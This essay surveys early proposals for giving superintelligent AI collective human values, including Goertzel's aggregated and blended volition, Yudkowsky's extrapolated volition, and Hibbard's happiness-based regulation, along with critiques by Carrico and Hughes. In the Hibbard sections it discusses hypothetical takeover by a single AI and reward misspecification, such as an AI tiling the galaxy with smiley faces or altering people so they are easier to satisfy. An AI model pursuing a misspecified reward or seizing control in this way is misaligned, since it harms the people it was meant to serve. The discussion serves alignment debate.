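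It is less clear that CEV would stop the wedding. Yudkowsky hoped it would not run individual lives, and it could cancel weddings only if there were wide agreement that AIs should do so. Goertzel's example is better evidence that "volition" is an odd word for what CEV extrapolates than that CEV would interfere in Fred's marriage.

Goertzel also doubted that there was one future Fred to consult. Fred might become many different people, depending on his surroundings and on chaotic events in his own mind. If the extrapolated Fred is an average of them all, somebody has to choose what kind of average, and the present Fred might not recognise any of them as himself. Yudkowsky had allowed for some of this by using "spread" for cases where an extrapolation becomes unpredictable and "muddle" for cases where a person's wishes contradict each other, as when someone will complain whether or not he gets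 a banana. Both were meant to make the AI more reluctant to act, but somebody still has to decide how much spread is too much.

Goertzel's remaining objection was that people become who they are partly by outgrowing their illusions. Fred might eventually realise that he doesn't love Susie in the right way. If an AI works this out first and arranges Fred's world accordingly, Fred gets the conclusion without the experience of reaching it. Goertzel therefore used "volition" in its ordinary sense, as roughly what a person chooses. By that definition, Fred's volition is to kill Steve and marry Susie.

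### Gobs and the four criteria

CAV has to combine Fred's wishes with everybody else's. The unit Goertzel uses for this is the "gobs", short for "goal and belief set". He kept goals and beliefs together because a goal often makes sense only given certain beliefs. For example, nobody can say what "pleasing God" requires without some beliefs about God. A person may hold several gobses to different degrees, and a gobs may contain contradictions.

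The AI also needs a "gobs metric", a measure of the distance between any two gobses. Two people who disagree only about the best tax rate should be close together, while a pacifist and a warlord should be far apart. The AI then searches for a gobs that does as well as possible on four criteria:

- **Logical consistency.** The goals and beliefs should not contradict each other.
- **Compactness.** A short description should be enough to specify the whole set. A few principles that explain many particular judgments are more compact than a long list of unrelated ones.
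- **Average similarity.** The set should be close, on average, to the gobses that people actually hold.
- **Evidence.** The beliefs in the set should have evidence behind them.

Under coherent aggregated volition (CAV), Fred's plan to kill Steve would probably drop out because few people share it, not because Fred would come to regret it. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) illustrated the difference with Bob Jones, who often longs to kill all Martians but deeply wishes to be nonviolent. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) excludes the killing because of Bob's wish to be nonviolent, while CAV excludes it because the desire is presumably uncommon and doesn't fit into a compact, consistent account of human values.

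The similarity criterion protects the Martians only while few people share Bob's wish to kill them. If most people wanted to kill them, similarity would count in favour of killing. The same problem arises for a society that accepts slavery, the kind of case that made Yudkowsky want extrapolation. The evidence criterion might remove false beliefs that people use to defend slavery, but it would not directly remove a slave owner's wish to keep his slaves. Goertzel admitted that CAV would probably inherit more of humanity's bad side than CEV. He expected CAV to evolve along with humanity, but he gave no rule for how or when the AI should revise its goal.

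He did make some allowance for reflection. The AI could compare its candidate with the gobses people display when in a reflective frame of mind, which would leave out the views of someone in a rage. He also thought it would be wise to teach people to reflect on their goals before applying CAV. Neither step goes nearly as far as Yudkowsky's extrapolation.

Goertzel was also cautious about correcting beliefs. He was responding partly to Roko Mijic, who had listed it as desirable for a superintelligence to revise any desire that depends on a factual mistake. Goertzel pointed out that people build their lives around false beliefs and nobody can easily predict how they would react to losing them, especially since each person's reaction depends on everyone else's. He wanted a bias towards the facts that would not always override what people felt.

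Compactness has a drawback that Goertzel did not discuss. Every additional human drive makes a gobs longer, so compactness counts against including it. If compactness has too much weight, CAV could reduce human values to a summary and lose whatever doesn't fit, which was Yudkowsky's complaint about lists of moral principles.

### Searching for a nearby answer

Goertzel thought CAV was more likely than CEV to stay close to what people already believe. His evidence came from experiments with PLN, a system for reasoning with probabilities. He started with an inconsistent set of beliefs and repaired it step by step, replacing one belief with another that fitted the rest better. Sometimes the result was very different from the original set, even though a consistent set existed close to the original.

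Suppose a person accepts the first of ten statements and rejects the other nine, but anyone who accepts one statement must logically accept the next. He notices the first contradiction and resolves it by accepting the second statement. That creates a contradiction with his rejection of the third, so he accepts that too, and eventually he has changed his mind about nine statements. He could have removed every contradiction by giving up the first. A search that compares whole sets of beliefs can find this smaller change, but a series of small repairs may miss it.

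Goertzel acknowledged that repairing beliefs is not exactly what CEV does. People who learn a lot may end up with views far from the ones they started with without anything having gone wrong. His experiments are a good reason to be careful about how an AI makes people's views consistent, but they do not establish that the best answer is close to what people think today. Yudkowsky expected moral progress to continue, so he had less reason to value closeness to current views.

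### What the builder still has to choose

Goertzel listed the "free parameters" that anyone implementing CAV would have to set: a way of averaging similarity, a measure of compactness, a logic for checking consistency, a way of measuring evidence and a search algorithm. Implementers would also have to decide how to trade off the four criteria. They could weight each criterion and add up the scores, or look for a "Pareto optimum", a gobs that no other gobs can beat on one criterion without doing worse on another. There may be many such gobses, so somebody would still have to choose between them.

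People may also disagree about the distances. Goertzel suggested choosing a metric that is compact and close to the metrics people use, but that requires a way to measure the distance between *metrics*. He thought a default measure would be enough for this and that going any further would be overkill.

The choice of averaging method can by itself determine the result, as this example, which is not Goertzel's, illustrates. Five people answer four yes-or-no questions, with 0 for no and 1 for yes. Three answer 0000 and two answer 1111. The distance between two sets of answers is the number of questions on which they differ, and the AI picks the set with the lowest total distance from the five people's answers.

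| Combined answers | Sum of distances | Sum of squared distances |
|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 8 | 32 |
| 0001 | 9 | 21 |
| 0011 | 10 | 20 |
| 0111 | 11 | 29 |
| 1111 | 12 | 48 |

If the AI adds up the distances and the lowest score wins, 0000 scores 8, because two people are each four answers away. An even split such as 0011 scores 10, because all five people are two answers away, so the majority gets its way on every question. If the AI squares each distance before adding, 0000 scores 32 (twice 16) and the split scores 20 (five times 4), so the compromise wins. Squaring makes one large disagreement count for more than several small ones adding up to the same distance. With an exponent of 1.5, which is between these two rules, the best answer gives the minority its way on only one question.

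Whoever sets the exponent therefore decides whether the minority gets nothing, a quarter or half of what it wants. There are also six ways to split four questions evenly, all of which score 20, so the other criteria are needed to choose among them. Suppose the first question is whether to build a hospital and the second is whether to raise the tax needed to pay for it. Consistency rules out 1001 and 1010, which would mean building the hospital without the tax. The choice among the remaining four then depends on compactness and evidence, and the answer may depend on how the builder measures those two criteria.

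Logicians had studied such combinations before CAV, under the name "belief merging". *Belief merging within fragments of propositional logic* (2014) credits Konieczny and Pino Pérez with work from 2002 on operators that select the possibilities closest to all the original sets of beliefs. *The Strategy-Proofness Landscape of Merging* (2011) uses the same count of differing answers and likewise leaves the aggregation function to be chosen. Its title refers to another problem, that people may gain by misreporting their beliefs. For example, if an AI averages numbers and four people say 4, a fifth person who wants 6 can raise the average from 4.4 to 5.2 by claiming to want 10. Goertzel imagined that builders would eventually read people's gobses from brain scans, which would make lying harder but require everyone to be scanned.

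Goertzel called the number of free parameters in CAV "a feature not a bug". He described CAV as a way for thoughtful people to produce a family of goals that were all friendly to humans, and he expected different groups to argue for different settings. He also suspected that CEV would have just as many parameters if anyone specified it precisely, in which case some weight buried in the program might determine whether Fred "really" wants to marry Susie. This is a fair reply to someone who prefers CEV because it looks less arbitrary, but somebody would still have to choose which goal in the family a superintelligence should pursue.

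### Tests on real populations

Researchers have since tried methods similar to the averaging part of CAV. In *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022) combined survey data from 34 European countries. They used the share of people in each country who considered religion important as a measure of how far the country preferred "religiosity" to "permissiveness". They also recorded how religious and non-religious people judged divorce and adoption by same-sex couples. They then looked for the Europe-wide values with the smallest total distance from the countries' own values, using different exponents in the distance calculation.

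With countries weighted by population and an exponent of 1, permissiveness won by about 56 to 44. With the exponent raised towards infinity, religiosity won by 58 to 42, and the combined judgment of adoption changed from favourable to unfavourable. At that extreme only the largest disagreement counts, so Georgia, which gave religiosity 94%, and the Czech Republic, which gave it 22%, settled the preference between the two values for the whole continent. The result of 58% is exactly halfway between their figures, and population made no difference to it.

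Lera-Leri and colleagues presented this as a simplified example, not a realistic account of European values, but it shows that the exponent can reverse a result on real data. It also complicates the lesson of the five people, because a high exponent that keeps a minority from being ignored can also give the most extreme members of a population a great deal of power.

*Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) allows several agreements instead of requiring one. People form groups with others whose values are close enough to theirs, and a limit sets how far an agreement can move from each person's own position. The paper tests the method on data from 876 people who took part in a consultation on energy policy in a Dutch municipality. The strictest limit tested produced 45 groups, many containing one person. A looser limit produced eight groups,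 and the loosest put everyone in one group.

The agreements reached by several groups fitted individuals better than a single consensus did. Some improvement is to be expected, since a one-person group would fit its member perfectly. The eight groups also had very different preferences. One ranked becoming the sustainable energy provider for the Netherlands first among six policies, and another ranked it last. A municipality can sometimes give different districts different policies, but one superintelligence cannot both build something and leave it unbuilt. Goertzel had suggested making an ensemble of AIs by varying CAV's parameters, but each AI would still take its goal from the whole population rather than from a single group.

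Companies that train chatbots already combine people's values in a cruder way. They ask people to judge a model's answers, train a scoring system on these judgments, and train the model to score well. Halpern and Micha (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe this as compressing many people's preferences into a single score. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that such data leave out the conditions people attach to their wishes, for example that an AI may do something on request but not by default. A majority's preferences can also outweigh other people's dislike of a behaviour.

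These studies are all relevant to Goertzel's similarity criterion, but none combines it with his tests of consistency, compactness and evidence, so none tests CAV as a whole. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026) distinguishes the ability to carry out an aggregation rule from the authority to choose one. An AI might apply every exponent perfectly and still have no right to decide which one a group should use. Goertzel also left open who should have that authority.

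### Letting people study each extrapolation

Five years before CAV, Goertzel had looked for a way to keep extrapolation but give living people a larger part in it. In his August 2005 message, *Iterated Collective Volition Extrapolation*, a Last Judge finds that human minds could settle into several end states. Goertzel considered letting the judge divide the universe among these end states, giving each one resources in proportion to how likely a random mind was to reach it. But he saw that the minds in all the end states might reject this division, or that only those in the judge's own might want it.

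He then proposed running the extrapolation repeatedly:

1. A machine extrapolates the collective volition of the human race as it is.
2. The human race studies the result together.
3. A second machine extrapolates the volition of the people who have studied the first result.
4. People study the second result, a third machine extrapolates their volition, and so on.

Goertzel wrote that if the first machine were perfectly correct, all the later ones should give the same answer. He expected the early machines to use many approximations, so he proposed continuing until the results stayed much the same for several rounds. People could then put some trust in the answer. He liked that the scheme explicitly involved the human race in deciding its own fate.

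Agreement between rounds shows that the answer has stopped changing, but not that it is right. Suppose the first machine reports that 60% of people would come to support some policy, and that each report persuades a quarter of the remaining opponents to join them. The next figures are 70%, 77.5% and about 83%, and they eventually settle near 100%. People would seem to have discovered a shared wish, though the reports had created much of it. The machines could also agree because they share an error.

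The scheme gives ordinary people more information than they would get under a Last Judge, but it doesn't give them a Last Judge's veto. People who study an extrapolation and hate it can only hope that their reaction changes the next one. Goertzel also didn't say who would decide when the results of enough rounds matched, or how billions of people could study anything collectively.

Goertzel offered the proposal mainly for "intellectual stimulation and amusement", and thought an accurate extrapolator would be far harder to build than a superhuman AI. He suggested that superhuman AIs might one day use the method to decide their own future. He also sketched a version in which AIs join humans in studying the results.

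### Blending instead of averaging

By 2012 Goertzel had decided that the name "coherent aggregated volition" misled people. In their paper on open-source AI, he and Pitt wrote that readers easily took it to mean the average of different views, which he had not intended. They preferred the name "coherent blended volition" (CBV).

The misreading was understandable, since average similarity was one of CAV's criteria. Averaging people's distances from a candidate is different from averaging their views, and in the example of the five people, adding the distances selected the majority's view. But Lera-Leri and colleagues proved that with an exponent of 2, their method gives exactly the weighted average of everyone's values. Whether CAV produces an average therefore depends partly on a parameter that Goertzel left open.

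A blend is supposed to combine the essential parts of several ideas into something new that makes sense as a whole. A houseboat, for instance, has a house's rooms and a boat's ability to float, but it is not an average of the two. Goertzel and Pitt took the idea from the cognitive scientists Gilles Fauconnier and Mark Turner, who had studied how people form new concepts. When a blend combines people's views of the world, those people must also agree that it contains enough of what mattered in their own views.

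LessWrong's summary gives a stronger version of this condition, that CBV would produce a solution no human would disagree with. But a person can accept that a compromise includes the essence of their view and still think it is a bad compromise. Goertzel and Pitt required people to agree about what was in the blend, which is easier than getting everyone to endorse the result, but still extremely difficult for the whole of humanity.

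Goertzel and Pitt's model was a method that had helped opponents talk to each other near the end of apartheid in South Africa. In this method, people with conflicting views explore possible futures together in detail. They get to know each other, stop arguing in abstractions, and sometimes find solutions neither side would have thought of alone. Goertzel and Pitt hoped that new internet tools could make this possible worldwide. They knew that the existing internet often did the opposite, by bringing like-minded people together, encouraging very short messages and showing people what they already liked.

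They suggested several more practical steps. Researchers could ask people about their values and about difficult cases, without waiting for brain scanners. An AI could moderate discussions between opposing groups, or summarise the views of a large panel and return the disagreements to the panel for another round. It could handle routine decisions using a profile of each person's beliefs, and let people take part directly on contentious issues. As a small precedent, they mentioned that in 2007 the New Zealand Police had invited the public to help draft a new policing law on a wiki.

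The main difference between CBV and CEV is that under CBV people do much of the thinking themselves, through long discussions, while CEV leaves it to a specialised program. Goertzel and Pitt thought CBV was a better way to define collective human values and much easier to achieve soon. They saw no strong reason to expect extrapolated wishes to converge, or to expect the result to make sense to humans if they did.

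Discussion may not converge either. The participants in South Africa had to share a country, and they could meet and test whether the others were sincere. A process for all humanity would have to include people who never met and people who refused to compromise. Goertzel and Pitt also wanted it to finish in time to guide the first powerful AIs, so the organisers would face pressure to declare agreement early. If an AI moderated, whoever trained it could influence the discussion meant to decide what AIs should value.

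Goertzel had called the choice of aggregation method a free parameter. More than a decade later, *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) proposed the "will of humanity" as a goal for AI but took no firm position on the right way to aggregate it.

### How far the schemes answer the charges

All three schemes make it somewhat harder for programmers to substitute their own values. CAV starts from views that people already hold, so outsiders could compare the result with surveys or rerun the calculation with other settings. CEV's predictions about a wiser humanity are harder to check. But a programmer who belonged to the majority of three could choose an exponent of 1 and truthfully say that the goal came from everyone. Publishing the parameters before collecting the data would help if the builders kept to them. In the iterated scheme, people would see each result, although they would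 rely on the machine to report it accurately. In CBV, the danger comes more from the people who choose the participants and write the summaries.

The schemes differ more over Hanson's fear that the attempt would provoke a war. CAV may be worse than CEV here because its results are easier to predict. Under CEV, rival groups can each believe that wiser people would agree with them, as Yudkowsky's imaginary terrorists did. Under CAV with an exponent of 1, the two people who answered 1111 can tell in advance that they will lose every question. Under the iterated scheme, groups could also see that they were about to lose. CBV gives people less reason to fight if they have actually agreed to the blend, but anyone left out of the discussion has as much reason as before.

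Goertzel's best answer to the fear of a last free decision was that CAV does not require a singleton. Mijic's list had included one superintelligence in control of the entire future. Goertzel thought it was too early to know whether that was best, and that nobody had to decide yet. CAV could provide the goal for a singleton, for one AI among many equals, or for a group of AIs. With several AIs of similar power, a mistake in one might not determine the entire future.

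That protection depends on the AIs remaining roughly equal. Goertzel and Pitt hoped that a community of AIs with similar ethics could correct any member that went wrong, but conceded that it could not reliably stop one that underwent a hard takeoff. *[link] Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, a LessWrong post about their paper, expressed the same doubt about their whole approach. CBV would give people a say before any AI took over, but neither CBV nor CAV includes a way for them to remove it afterwards.

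The question of the builders' authority came up in the comments on the original CAV post, where Tim Tyler asked whether the plan was meant for a superintelligence built by a benevolent government that held all its citizens in equal regard, and whether that was particularly likely. Goertzel preferred not to estimate the odds and did not assume that a government would build one first. He could easily imagine a private organisation building a superhuman AI, giving it a goal based on CAV, and "then striking a mutually agreeable deal with existing governments".

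In that story the organisation chooses the goal before it negotiates. The governments would be bargaining with the owner of a machine more capable than they were, and the people whose goals and beliefs it had used would take no part in the negotiations. CAV would count everybody's views but would not give anybody a say over whether to build the AI, which parameters to use or what the deal should contain. The iterated scheme would consult people more often, but only to provide input for the next extrapolation. CBV comes closest to asking for their consent, and it fits Goertzel and Pitt's stated distrust of self-appointed elites, "even if they are genuine saints". But they did not say what would oblige a builder to adopt the blend.

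Tyler also asked what would happen if intelligent machines arrived before the brain scanners. Goertzel replied that an AI "oriented generally toward pleasing people" might invent the scanners and apply CAV itself. Tyler objected that this assumed the problem was already solved, since anyone who could build such an AI would have got past the hardest part.

Another commenter, Ed Porter, doubted that the elites of any country would hand control of the world's most powerful technology to the will of the people. He wanted to make governments and companies more accountable first. Goertzel expected politics to change little as long as human brains stayed the same, and put more hope in AI and brain modification. Hibbard had already complained in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005) that Yudkowsky's scheme discounted politics before the singularity. The same complaint applies to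 a private builder who chooses a goal before approaching governments with an offer.

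## Bill Hibbard and Dale Carrico: the decision belongs to democratic politics

Hibbard thought elected governments should decide what values a powerful AI may have, long before a private builder came to them with an offer. He thought a popular movement would have to push them to act. Hanson also relied on law, but he expected robots to obey it because it served their interests as traders, whereas Hibbard wanted the law to set the machines' values directly.

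In *Super-intelligent Machines*, a column for a computer graphics journal, Hibbard (2001) predicted that superintelligent machines would tend towards monopoly, with one or a few enormous minds in constant contact with everyone. He proposed giving them "unconditional love for all humans". Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire the result of this learning into more intelligent machines as their basic values. He didn't expect voters to accept a ban on intelligent machines, because wealth without work would be too tempting. But he thought they would support a law requiring the machines to love everybody, much as they support safety rules for cars and household chemicals.

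### The critique of 2003

Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, made four numbered objections to the Institute's programme as it stood before CEV.

1. The Institute ignored politics. *Creating Friendly AI* had predicted that any rules Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable", and it relied on the most advanced projects having the brightest researchers. Hibbard answered that history shows the danger of trusting individuals' good intentions.
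2. The guidelines used words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them strictly.
3. An AI could not work out what friendliness meant until it was already superintelligent, because it would first have to separate what all humans share from what varies between them. Until then, programmers would choose the values that guided its learning.
4. The Institute treated intelligence as Bayesian reasoning, which means updating beliefs by the rules of probability. Hibbard thought reasoning grows out of sense experience and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to repeat whatever earns it a reward.

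The complaints about undefined words and missing early values were also political, because a company could define "good" to serve its owners. Hibbard did not expect researchers to stay in charge. Individuals would have the breakthrough ideas, but wealthy organisations would hire them, buy their work or seize it. The most powerful AIs would run on computers costing five billion dollars, and their owners would choose the AIs' values. Corporations would choose profit, and governments political and military power. He thought only a strong public movement could make them protect everybody's interests, through regulation and an agency to enforce it.

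### The Institute's reply

The next day Yudkowsky (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, wrote: "There is nothing to fight over." He thought that few people want to destroy the world and that the danger was somebody doing it by accident. He argued that a company building an AI for profit would lose control of it, as he later argued about al-Qaeda's programmers. He also argued that anybody who did know how to give an AI chosen values could just as easily give it values that represented all humanity.

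That is true of ability but not of motive. A company that could build either kind of AI might still prefer the one that served its shareholders. Yudkowsky replied that he found it hard to believe anyone capable of mastering the art would use it for something "so small and mean". Hibbard had objected to this kind of trust in researchers' character.

Yudkowsky also thought Hibbard's politics depended on six assumptions about AI:

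- AIs are tools that serve their users' short-term goals.
- Everyone has much the same designs, so an AI's power depends on the computing behind it.
- No AI pulls ahead by suddenly improving itself.
- Anyone can give an AI any morality.
- Officials can tell from a design whether it is safe.
- Some features of a design have effects that the public can understand and has reason to dispute.

He rejected all six. If people could understand the choices and vote on them, he wrote, he might dismiss the subject as ordinary politics.

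Hibbard replied on 11 May that he had never called safe AI easy or its regulation simple. He pointed out that officials already inspected nuclear plants, and that American voters had decided through their political system to stop building new ones. He also wanted the people who taught young AIs to be publicly monitored, and screened like people who control major weapons. He thought there was plenty for the public to vote on, since an AI built for military victory might kill a great many people.

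Goertzel joined the discussion and suggested that the main issue was speed. People could use regulation and careful review if they approached true AI gradually, but a hard takeoff would leave no time for either. On 26 May Hibbard agreed that regulation would come too late if machines developed too fast for governments to react. But he expected years or decades between the first intelligent machines and the singularity, partly because a machine would need experience to acquire good judgment. He also doubted that anyone could hide the first intelligent machines for long in a country full of whistle-blowers.

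### One enforceable regulation

Yudkowsky's standing challenge to people who wanted regulation was to name one rule that would improve the chances of a safe outcome, in enough detail that it could be enforced. Hibbard attempted this on 29 May, after warning that he had no practical experience of politics or law enforcement.

Hibbard's rule covered any machine that learns and can perform at least N mathematical operations a second. Such a machine would need to have human happiness as its only initial reinforcement value, and experts in human behaviour would train the software that recognised happiness. He guessed that N should be about 10<sup>15</sup>, high enough to exempt most ordinary computing.

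In the strict version, only a government project could build these machines. It would resemble the Manhattan Project, with several competing designs and reviews overseen by the national academies of science and engineering. The government could also limit chips on open sale to a thousandth or a ten-thousandth of the threshold speed. At a thousandth, each legal chip could perform 10<sup>12</sup> operations a second, and an outlaw would need a thousand of them to reach the threshold. Hibbard suggested a built-in mechanism to shut the chips down if someone linked too many without an inspection certificate. Police would cultivate informers, and treaties would create international inspectors like those for nuclear material. A milder version would license private projects and place inspectors inside their design teams.

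Hibbard listed several events that could defeat the plan. For example, somebody might achieve human-level intelligence with only 10<sup>11</sup> operations a second. The legal threshold would then be 10,000 times too high, and a single chip from a shop would be more than enough. He also feared that a fast-growing AI might frighten governments into a "national security war over AI", five years before Hanson gave a similar warning. As a remedy, Hibbard proposed involving the public early, since people resist changes that others force on them.

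Yudkowsky replied the same day, arguing that the proposed value was fatal. A machine that sought happy faces and voices could satisfy itself with drugged humans, or with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". It would seem to work until it was powerful enough to replace people. He added, "There is no divine right of democracy; it does not confer infallibility." He thought Congress was dangerous because it could not understand how little it knew.

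Hibbard replied that a truly intelligent machine would build a rich model of happiness that included family, freedom and useful work. He said he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording. He wrote that everyone would have to decide whether to trust "their elected representatives or the SIAI".

Yudkowsky's objection was especially serious for a regulation, because the law would have put the same value into every powerful AI. If that value was a mistake, having competing designs would offer little protection. Hibbard expected professionals to improve his draft, and a legislature can correct a bad law, but only if it still has time after the first failure.

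By then Hibbard had concluded that the Institute felt "contempt for the democratic process". In one of the two messages he cited as evidence, Samantha Atkins (2003) had written that most Americans believe in demons, can't find Iraq on a map and barely understand simple algebra. Her message is weak evidence of the Institute's views, since she later criticised CEV herself. Yudkowsky himself complained about the competence of legislators. He soon gave everyone equal weight in CEV, but this did not require much faith in the public's present judgment.

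### Politics before the singularity

In December 2005 Hibbard assessed CEV. He credited the new theory with removing the undefined words, but his first objection (1.1) was that it "discounts pre-singularity politics". He read the 2004 paper as advising people to ignore political fights over AI because well-intentioned and ill-intentioned designers were equally likely to fail. The only path to safety then seemed to be for the Institute to finish first.

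Hibbard found this hard to imagine when the Institute's competitors included Google, IBM, Microsoft and the American defence department. If it did get ahead, he expected the government to take over the project and threaten the Institute's staff with prison if they continued. He cited the case of George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee who applied for a patent on an encryption device in 1977. The government tried to suppress his work because it threatened the government's ability to read foreign codes.

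The precedent supports Hibbard's claim that a government may intervene in a small project, but is less encouraging for public control. He noted that a flood of research on cryptography followed and the government more or less gave up. His proposal for AI would fail if the regulator gave up in the same way.

He also asked what would happen if CEV shut itself down as a safeguard because it could not find a reliable answer. He thought this quite likely, since an AI can only predict a range of possible futures and humanity might want different things in each. After a shutdown, other people could still build a superintelligence by another method. The Institute's followers might then enter politics to stop them, but Hibbard thought they would lose, because voters would be enjoying the benefits of increasingly intelligent machines. The objection is strong, since Yudkowsky himself expected the next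 team to be careless.

The rest of the critique was more technical. In objection 1.2, Hibbard repeated that the Institute had specified no values for the period before the AI matured. The Institute had said that an optimising process without consciousness did not need them. Hibbard answered that human brains and evolution, the two examples of intelligence in nature, both depend heavily on reinforcement.

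Under 1.3 he argued that extrapolation belongs to the theory of intelligence, because any intelligent system predicts the future. Without extrapolation, he thought CEV was much like his own plan to add up everyone's happiness, giving extra weight to the future and to unhappiness. But even a perfect forecast of Fred's actual future might not show what he *would* want if he knew things he may never learn.

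Objection 2 was that the paper mocked machines that would mistake toy faces for happy people, yet relied on its own AI to recognise human screams. Objection 3 was that it imagined a "final" state for humanity, whereas history has no natural end. This was a little unfair to Yudkowsky, who had told him in 2003 that no civilisation should leave a permanent mark on the next billion years. Objection 4 was to the Institute's plan to prove that an AI's goal would never change. It cited Gödel's theorem, which shows that a consistent formal system leaves some truths unprovable, but the theorem does not by itself show that this proof is impossible.

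Hibbard (2006) put the political charge most directly in *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*. He asked whether the Institute intended to build AI first and "take over the world before governments have time to react" and, if not, how anyone would enforce its design without government action. Yudkowsky had told him in 2003 that nobody could force Friendly AI on an unwilling builder. The Institute would therefore have to persuade every builder or finish before those it could not persuade.

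### A galaxy of smiling faces

In a 2006 draft chapter for a book Bostrom was editing, Yudkowsky used Hibbard's 2001 column as an example of technical failure. He asked whether a superintelligence with Hibbard's hard-wired values would cover the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. He compared this failure to that of a US Army neural network that was supposed to detect camouflaged tanks in photographs but learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

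In *Re: Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) complained that he had never proposed using the Army's kind of network, and that Yudkowsky was criticising an idea Hibbard had already replaced. His 2004 version had two learning processes. One would keep learning to recognise humans and their happiness, guided by whether people agreed with it, while the other learned how to make them happy.

Yudkowsky said he had singled out Hibbard because the editors wanted him to quote specific people and Hibbard had published the idea in a peer-reviewed journal. He saw no relevant difference in the new version. He argued that a young AI cannot fill the galaxy with toy faces, so its teachers never get to mark them as wrong, and that once it can, a vast number of tiny smiles outweighs people's frowns. He added that Hibbard seemed to consider Friendly AI fairly easy in theory and mainly a political problem.

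The next day Hibbard abandoned hard-wired recognition of emotions but kept long-term human happiness as the basic value. He challenged Yudkowsky to attack a stronger design in which the AI would give the dead the worst possible score, so it would gain nothing by killing unhappy people.

On 12 June Yudkowsky separated two abilities that he thought Hibbard was confusing. Any capable AI can *tell apart* a human smile and a toy smile, because the images differ, but it may not *classify* them as its makers would wish. In his example, the AI is trained on 15 items: three human smiles marked as good, and twelve dogs, cats, boats and cars marked as bad. The rule "human smiles are good" fits these items, and so does "anything smile-shaped is good". The mature AI then meets 18 new items, including two human smiles and three smiley faces. The first rule selects only the two human smiles, while the second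 also selects the three smiley faces. More computing power will not help the AI determine which rule its makers had in mind, because both fit the training items.

Hibbard answered that humans broadly agree on what counts as a human, and that an AI rewarded for agreeing with them would learn to classify things as they do. In his public response, *Reply to AIRisk* (Hibbard, 2006), he called it contradictory to imagine a machine clever enough to control a galaxy but too stupid to distinguish a toy from a face.

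Yudkowsky's distinction removes the contradiction, because the machine may understand what people meant and still pursue what its training rewarded. Rewarding agreement does not solve the problem either. Yudkowsky had imagined a machine that satisfied such a rule with molecular loudspeakers chirping approval. He returned to Hibbard's proposal in the blog post *Magical Categories*, which opens with the 2001 passage.

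Hibbard later gave up the idea for another reason. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) acknowledged that an AI rewarded for people's life satisfaction would alter people to make them easier to satisfy. He still considered the smiley-face argument mistaken but now called it moot. Yudkowsky had raised a similar worry in 2004. The regulation Hibbard drafted in 2003 had the same flaw, so a government that enacted it would have required by law a goal he later abandoned. This counts against his draft but not necessarily against public control, since the Institute's early designs had not lasted either. In the 2006 exchange, Yudkowsky could not think of any positive proposal in *Creating Friendly AI* that he would still call correct.

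### Carrico and the marginal subculture

Carrico had little interest in the engineering. He criticised what he called "Superlative" talk about technology, which treats technology as if it developed by itself and gives it an almost religious significance. A reader named Nick Tarleton objected that general AI or molecular nanotechnology (machinery that builds things atom by atom) might let small groups achieve their goals largely independent of social and political forces.

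Carrico (2007), in *Still More on Superlativity*, replied that he probably disagreed "decisively". He did not believe marginal subcultures could bring about their favourite futures on their own, through fervent effort. He accepted that new technology can suddenly shift power between groups, and expected malware to do this many times. But he thought discussing distant, idealised machines made people worse at dealing with such shifts, and sometimes served a dislike of democracy.

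Tarleton replied in the comments that how likely a small group is to build something that gives it a large advantage is "largely a technical question". If only a state or a giant company can afford the work, he argued, the motives of states and companies deserve most of the attention. If a few skilled people can do it with modest resources, much may depend on who does it first. Smaller groups might also hack into a technology that began with massive investment. He added that a religious tone is not evidence that a machine is impossible.

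Carrico did not estimate the odds. He compared the technical debates to monks' calculations of how many angels fit on a pin, which can take real ingenuity but which outsiders have no obligation to join. He thought futurist talk did its harm in the present, by spreading hype and fear and by encouraging the view that ordinary people should not have a say. He may well have been right, but his point doesn't answer Tarleton, because a subculture can be bad for democracy and also right about what a small team could build.

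Carrico also weakened his own claim. He wrote that futurist subcultures *should* have almost no influence over technological change, and explained that he couldn't write "will" because neoliberals and neoconservatives, another minority that was never popular, had already reshaped the world. But they did so largely through governments, which voters can replace, and Tarleton's small group might not need a government.

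A commenter called jfehlinger defended Carrico, arguing that nobody had shown the wider intellectual world that such AI was feasible. Another reader asked which advances would justify serious work on safety, and suggested several, including AI proofs of major open problems in mathematics. Jfehlinger conceded that these would be "pretty interesting developments". AI systems have since produced such proofs, so his doubt looks weaker now. But very rich companies built those systems, which is closer to Hibbard's forecast than to Tarleton's picture of a few people with modest resources.

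### Hughes and enlightened despotism

James Hughes, who directed the IEET, criticised the Institute from inside the movement that Carrico attacked. He was a transhumanist, meaning that he wanted people to use technology to overcome human limits. In *Problems of Transhumanism*, Hughes (2010) placed CEV in the tradition of enlightened despots such as Frederick II of Prussia, who claimed to know their subjects' interests better than the subjects did. Like Hibbard, he was also reminded of Marxists, and he compared CEV to the Marxist-Leninist idea that the Party perfectly expresses the general will while the masses misunderstand their own interests.

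Hughes argued that the Institute preferred elites to voters, citing Yudkowsky's remark that it is "vastly easier to obtain a hundred million dollars of funding" than to achieve global political change. He noted that the attitude also existed outside the Institute. In surveys of the World Transhumanist Association in 2005 and 2007, a third of respondents would not affirm that liberal democracy was the best existing political system.

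The comparison with the Party fits CEV in one important way, because both replace what people say they want with somebody else's account of what they really want. It fits less well in that Party officials keep their power, while Yudkowsky's programmers would have no special role after the final step. Hughes also quoted Yudkowsky as calling it silly and harmful to argue with one's own extrapolated volition, but Yudkowsky had written that he would feel free to disagree with his own.

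American health care reform had just stalled and the climate talks had collapsed when Hughes admitted that he too would be tempted by an enlightened machine despot if he thought it the only way forward. He hoped instead that better-educated citizens, helped by AI and cognitive enhancement, would strengthen democracy. Carrico had already dismissed this kind of democratic transhumanism as "a presumably more progressive Robot Cult" in *james hughes flogs for robot cult* (Carrico, 2009).

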